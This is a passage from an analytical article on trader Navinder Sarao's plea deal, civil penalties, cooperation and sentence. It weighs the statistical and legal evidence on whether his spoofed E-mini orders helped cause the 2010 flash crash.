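The sentencing calculation in the agreement excludes the crash. Federal guidelines assign points to an offence, and the total corresponds to a range of months in prison. Fraud starts at 7 points. The two sides added 20 for Sarao's gain of about $12.9 million, 2 for having ten or more victims and 2 for sophisticated methods, then subtracted 3 because he had accepted responsibility and pleaded guilty in good time. The total of 28 gave a range of 78 to 97 months. The guidelines normally measure a fraud by the victims' losses, but the two sides used his gain instead. Counting even a small share of the losses in the crash could have produced a much longer range.

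The civil case ended the same month with the consent order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The court's most direct finding about the crash was that Sarao's actions on 6 May "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance". It then cited the preliminary findings of the CFTC and SEC that an imbalance had contributed to a sudden loss of liquidity, which had contributed to the fall in the E-mini. The order links Sarao to the crash through the agencies' earlier conclusions and does not measure his part in it. The court separately found that he had created artificial prices several times that day, which would be true even if the crash had other causes.

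Besides these agreed findings, Sarao admitted every allegation in the CFTC's complaint and promised never to deny any of them in public, directly or indirectly. He may still testify freely and take legal positions in cases that do not involve the CFTC. Because of that promise, his public silence about the crash since 2016 is not evidence that he accepts the government's account.

The order also banned him from futures trading for life and required him to give up $12,871,587.26, his combined profit from layering, the Back-of-Queue program and the 2,000-lot orders. The court added a penalty of $25,743,174.52, twice that sum. Neither amount includes other people's losses in the crash.

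The first instalment was $6,960,102.60 from a frozen account, and any profits he surrendered in the criminal case counted towards the same debt. The authorities were still recovering money in December 2023, when the criminal court issued a preliminary forfeiture order for another $570,557.14.

### Cooperation and the Thakkar trial

Sarao's plea agreement required him to help prosecutors and to testify if asked, and postponed his sentencing until he had finished. Unusually, prosecutors let him return to Britain in the meantime. According to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader*, he spent days with them in London going through videos he had made and teaching American officials about spoofing.

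In 2019 he also testified in Chicago at the trial of Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written the Back-of-Queue program for him. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiring with Sarao and with aiding and abetting his spoofing. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy before the jury began deliberating, the jurors could not agree on the remaining counts, and prosecutors dropped the case. To convict Thakkar, they had to show that he knew what Sarao meant to do with the software and intended to help. That is much harder to prove than the guilt of Sarao himself, who had written about "my spoofs".

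### The sentence

On 28 January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced Sarao to time served, which was four months in a London jail, and to a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for no further time in prison, citing his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). They also cited his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome, as BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported, and his loss of most of his gains to fraudsters, according to City A.M.'s *US recommends no jail time for flash crash trader*.

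The London Economic reported that both sides described Sarao as treating trading like a video game where he collected points, and that prosecutors accepted that he was not motivated by greed. His lawyer, Roger Burlingame, said Sarao "cannot turn off his autism and focus on what is important", as quoted in BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Culprit Seen as Childlike Gamer Not Fit for Prison*.

These reasons for leniency have no bearing on what caused the crash. News reports of the sentence differed on his role in it. The Los Angeles Times wrote that his trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off, while The London Economic wrote that he "helped trigger" it. The criminal court did not need to decide which was right, because the two counts about 6 May were due to be dismissed and his punishment was calculated from his profits.

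## Did his orders help to cause the crash?

The government's case that Sarao contributed to the crash has five steps: he placed false orders; these increased the surplus of offers over bids; other traders took this as a sign that the price would fall, and sold or withdrew their own bids; liquidity disappeared; and the price collapsed. In its complaint, the CFTC supported the first two steps with order records and the third with expert evidence. For the last two, it relied on preliminary findings that it and the SEC had published in May 2010, nearly five years before it charged him.

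### How much of the imbalance was his

Sarao's layered orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the visible offers before he cancelled them at 1:40. They then totalled 3,600 lots, nearly equal to the remaining bids. If his share was still in that range, there were roughly 12,400 to 18,000 lots on offer, about three and a half to five times the bids. If other traders would have left the same orders in the book without his, offers would still have been about two and a half to four times the bids, leaving the book badly lopsided.

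Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later examined the order book millisecond by millisecond. They found that buy and sell orders were fairly balanced near the market price, but sell orders outweighed buy orders further away, roughly where Sarao's program placed its orders. This imbalance was far above its usual level in the half-hour before the crash. It was also high on several days in late April and early May, when Sarao was also layering, but the market did not crash on those days.

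On 6 May the imbalance returned to its earlier level only after the trading halt. Sarao had cancelled his layered orders more than five minutes before that, so by then most of the imbalance probably came from buyers leaving.

### How other traders reacted

False offers lower a price only if other traders respond by selling or by no longer buying. Peterson (2015), in *Flash Crash, or Flash in the Pan?*, gives an invented example in which the best bids are for 35 lots at 100.00 and 71 lots at 99.99, including ten from a spoofer at 99.99. The spoofer then offers 5,000 lots at 100.03. Traders offering 61 lots at 100.04 doubt that they will ever sell behind such a large order, so they cut their price to 100.00 and fill all the bids there. Others, offering 123 lots at 100.05, cut their price to 99.99 and sell to all the bidders there, including the spoofer.

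In this example, only genuine sellers drive the price down, so how far it falls depends on how many traders believe the false order, not on the order's size. Some traders may not have believed Sarao's orders, since a block of offers that always stays the same distance from the market price looks odd to anyone watching closely.

The CFTC's evidence on this point came from Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, reported Hendershott's figures in his blog post *A Matter of Magnitudes* (2015) in order to attack them. Hendershott first measured how the E-mini's price moved in the five seconds after an imbalance appeared. After the largest imbalances, it moved by about 0.06 basis points, or roughly a thirty-fifth of a tick, since one tick was then worth about two basis points.

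Hendershott's second method was a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which orders and prices can affect each other over time. Sarao usually placed his layered orders at levels 4 to 7 of the book, three to six ticks above the best ask. Hendershott estimated that a new offer of 1,000 lots at those levels lowered the price by about 0.3 basis points, or a seventh of a tick.

Both estimates cover everyone's orders. Pirrong asked why Hendershott had not put Sarao's own orders into the model, since their effect was the question. Hendershott did report that the price fell after Sarao switched on his program and rose after he switched it off. Both movements were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. But in a very large sample even a trivial movement can be significant, and Hendershott did not say how large these were. The consent order later put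 the average fall while the program ran at slightly more than one tick.

Pirrong also objected to the sample of days on which the CFTC built its case. It included the day of the crash and the two days before it, which a random draw would be very unlikely to produce. This is a good reason not to treat the sample as typical of Sarao's trading, but it matters less to the question of what happened on 6 May.

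Some independent evidence supports the idea that traders react to the shape of the order book. Condie and Warnick found that, for most of the shares they tested, changes in its shape predict prices 10, 60 and 600 seconds later. This makes it plausible that spoofing can move prices. But genuine orders reflect what investors want, so a book full of them could predict prices even if false orders had little effect.

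Lawrence Harris, a finance professor at the University of Southern California, testified for Sarao at the extradition hearing. According to Purdy's ruling, he said that Sarao's orders "did not and could not compel traders to do anything". That is true, but any deception works by influencing what people choose to do. Harris's own textbook describes spoofing orders as a way to give the impression that prices may soon fall.

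Harris's evidence on the crash itself was more useful to the defence. He called the mutual fund group's sale "by far and away the primary cause", and said that its software had exhausted the buyers in a destructive feedback loop. He accepted that, unlike Hendershott, he had not analysed Sarao's trading data, so he could explain why the market might have crashed without Sarao but not how much difference Sarao's orders had made.

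### The orders disappeared before the plunge

According to the CFTC, Sarao typically let the price rebound for two or three minutes after he cancelled his layered orders and then began again. On 6 May he cancelled them at 1:40:12. The E-mini fell by 3 per cent between 1:41 and 1:44, and by another 1.7 per cent in fifteen seconds at 1:45. If his cancellations usually let the price rise, he removed a source of downward pressure just before the steepest part of the fall.

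This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layered orders were pushing the price down as it crashed. They could still have had a delayed effect. The E-mini had lost 361 basis points during the long layering cycle, and if Sarao's orders caused part of that loss, they may have helped drive out buyers who could not afford to lose more. Those buyers would have had little reason to return as soon as his offers disappeared. In its complaint, the CFTC does not identify any buyer who left for this reason.

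Sarao's 188- and 289-lot orders fit the timing of the crash better, because he kept placing them until about 1:45. But even if each of the 135 orders stayed in the book for two seconds and none overlapped, they were there for only four and a half of the 72 minutes in which he was using them. Hendershott's published estimates do not isolate these orders, so they provide little evidence about what this part of Sarao's spoofing did.

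### A test on 34 days

Aldrich and colleagues checked Hendershott's kind of analysis on a wider sample. They took two days a month from April 2010 to August 2011, 34 in all, mostly at random but including the day of the crash. Their exchange data showed every change at the ten best prices on each side, though not who had placed the orders. They divided each day into five-second intervals and estimated the equation

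*r*(t) = β₀ + β₁ × *d*(t − 1) + error,

where *r*(t) is the percentage change in price during one interval and *d*(t − 1) is the number of lots offered minus the number bid for in the interval before. If a surplus of offers tends to push the price down, β₁ is negative. The table shows their estimates of β₁ in basis points for a surplus of 2,400 lots, the size of four 600-lot layered orders. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

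| Part of the order book | With the crash day | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (best bid and ask) | +0.0647* | +0.0698* |
| Levels 2 and 3 | +0.0072 | +0.0087 |
| Levels 4 to 7 | −0.0135* | −0.0084 |
| Levels 8 to 10 | −0.0099 | −0.0062 |
| All ten levels | −0.0026 | +0.0003 |

At levels 4 to 7, where Sarao layered his orders, the surplus lowered the price by an estimated 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the few minutes before the halt, roughly 37,000 times as much.

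The positive figures at the best price look strange because they imply that the price tends to rise when offers outnumber bids. Aldrich and colleagues think this comes from how the book refills. When buyers clear the last few offers at the best ask, the next price up becomes the best ask, and it usually has many more lots waiting. For a moment offers seem to far outnumber bids, and then the price moves back.

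The estimate for levels 4 to 7 is no longer significant without the crash day. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that Sarao's orders happened to be in the book while other forces were driving the price down. His trading habits make this more likely. In a 2012 email that LaBerta quoted, Sarao wrote that he had made most of his net worth in "no more than 20 days trading", when the market was especially volatile. If he traded most heavily on days like that, his orders would often coincide with sharp falls even if they had no effect. But leaving out the crash day also removes the day on which his orders might have had an unusually large effect.

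They also fitted a structural vector autoregression, which allows prices, trades and imbalances at different levels to influence one another. In this model, the negative effect at levels 4 to 7 weakened when they excluded the crash day but did not vanish. They estimated that 2,400 extra lots never moved the price by more than about 0.02 basis points, even after two minutes. Hendershott's figure of 0.3 basis points per 1,000 lots implies about 0.7 basis points for an order of that size, which is more than thirty times as much but still only a third of a tick.

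### From five seconds to two hours

Sarao's layered orders kept 3,000 lots in the book for about 116 minutes and 3,600 for the next 27. If 2,400 lots lower the price by 0.0135 basis points in every five-second interval, and the effect is proportional to the number of lots and adds up across intervals, his orders would have lowered the price by roughly 30 basis points. That is a twelfth of the 361 basis points that the E-mini lost in those 143 minutes. With the estimate that leaves out the crash day, the total is about 19.

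These totals apply to the slide before 1:40, not the plunge that followed. They could be too high, because the estimate may reflect other causes of the fall, or much too low, because the equation assumes that an extra lot on offer has the same effect whether bids are plentiful or scarce. The market was working normally on nearly all of the 34 days, but by 1:40 on 6 May there were so few bids that Sarao's orders were nearly as large as all the bids combined. If some firms' programs stopped buying once the imbalance passed a set limit, his orders could have had almost no effect until the imbalance reached that limit and a very large effect afterwards. An average over mostly ordinary days would hardly show this.

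### A crash without a spoofer

Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulation to see whether a market could crash without anyone like Sarao. It has two high-frequency traders and a third agent that represents everyone else. At each step the computer picks one of them to act. The third agent either trades a single lot at the best price or adds an order to the book, and is equally likely to buy or sell. The high-frequency traders normally behave the same way. But if the price has fallen by two ticks or more over the last two steps, they sell to every buyer at the best bid and then quote one tick lower. They do the reverse after a rise.

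Each run has 100,000 steps, representing about 17 minutes of trading. A crash is any price move of more than 5 per cent, up or down, within about a minute. To represent the mutual fund group's sale, Aldrich and colleagues raised the third agent's chance of selling from 50 to 54 per cent. They ran each version 100 times.

| How often the third agent acts | Runs that crash, no large seller | Runs that crash, large seller |
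|---|---|---|
| 80% of steps | 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 5% | 87% | 95% |

In the model, crashes become common as ordinary traders leave, because a chance run of falling prices then makes the high-frequency traders sell to each other, with nobody to stop the fall. The large seller makes such a run more likely. The percentages mean little, since real markets do not crash in half of all 17-minute periods, and Aldrich and colleagues call the traders' rules stylised.

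The simulation shows that thin liquidity and one large sale, the causes given in the 2010 account, can produce a crash without a spoofer. It cannot show that Sarao had no effect, because it does not include him. It also takes the number of ordinary traders as given, whereas the government claimed that Sarao helped to drive them away. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now disprove the possibility that trading programs reacted to imbalances deep in the order book and that this led other traders to leave.

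Their data also suggested another reason traders might have left. From 1:42:45, some trades in the S&P 500 fund SPY reached the public price feed up to 90 seconds late. For three and a half minutes nothing marked them as late, so the reported price jumped back and forth between old and current levels. Programs that received these prices may have stopped trading because they could not determine what SPY was worth. Aldrich and colleagues could not say whether the delays helped to cause the crash or resulted from it.

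### Hundreds of days without a crash

The CFTC counted at least 442 days on which Sarao used the layering program. In *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, the lawyer Steven Lofchie asked how trading that had so little effect on the other days could have mattered so much on the day of the crash. On the twelve days that the CFTC studied closely, Sarao's share of the offers sometimes reached 40 per cent, a larger share than in the two hours before the crash.

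This record is strong evidence that his spoofing could not crash a healthy market by itself. It is weaker evidence about 6 May, when buyers were already scarce and the mutual fund group was selling exceptionally fast. The group had also sold the same amount before, more slowly, without causing a crash, but few people conclude from this that its sale on 6 May was harmless.

Lofchie also criticised the end of Hendershott's statement to the court. Hendershott wrote that the layering had added to the imbalance and to other conditions which "the regulators say led to the liquidity deterioration" before the crash. Lofchie pointed out that everyone with an order in the book contributes to one side or the other, and that Hendershott had left it to the regulators to say that liquidity deteriorated and had said only that this came before the crash. The CFTC's own expert therefore gave no opinion of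 his own on whether these conditions reduced liquidity, or whether the loss of liquidity caused the crash.

### But-for cause, contribution and foreseeability

Sarao's spoofing was a but-for cause if the crash would not have happened without it. Proving this would mean replaying the day without him, which HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* calls "an exercise of fiction". A good model could substitute for the replay, but it would have to predict how thousands of traders would have reacted to a different order book. Aldrich and colleagues think the spoofing was probably not a but-for cause, because market conditions and the large sale are enough to explain the crash.

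Saying that Sarao contributed to the crash is a weaker claim than saying he caused it, because he could have made it deeper or more likely even if it would have happened anyway. But every seller that day contributed in Lofchie's sense, so the claim means little without the size of his contribution. The price estimates suggest that it was small, though they are less reliable for the last few minutes before 1:40, when bids were scarcest.

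Whether Sarao could have foreseen the crash might have affected his sentence, because the US guidelines define the actual loss from a fraud as the "reasonably foreseeable pecuniary harm" that it caused. Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the crash, even if his orders were a but-for cause. The days when he used layering and no crash followed are much better evidence about foreseeability than about causation. By May 2010 he had seen his layering move prices by a tick or so, and nothing in that experience suggested that prices could fall 500 basis points in a few minutes.

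### Small causes in an unstable market

Clearfield and Weatherall (2015), in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, reject the search for a single culprit. They argue that modern markets are tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spreads to others faster than people can respond. Many firms' programs use similar data and safety checks, so they tend to stop trading together. They compare the market to a pile of sand on which someone drops grains one at a time. Nearly all the grains stay where they land, until one no bigger than the others sets off an avalanche. The pile had become unstable, and another grain would have done the same.

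On this view, Sarao's orders could have tipped the market into a crash even though their usual effect was tiny. So could the mutual fund group's sale, or something that nobody has noticed. This answers the objection that the estimated effect of his orders on prices is too small to explain the crash, but it also makes it very hard to prove that they helped to cause it. Pirrong accepts that small changes can have huge effects in such a system, as when a butterfly causes a hurricane, but he replies that nobody can say which of the billions of butterflies in the Amazon caused a particular storm.

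Neither side tested the comparison against data from 6 May, and it doesn't account for some disturbances being much larger than others. Sarao's orders made up at least a fifth of the visible offers for more than two hours, so they were more likely to tip an unstable market than a seven-lot order, the typical size for other traders. The mutual fund group's sale is an even stronger candidate because it consisted of real trades, which used up bids, and it continued throughout the plunge.
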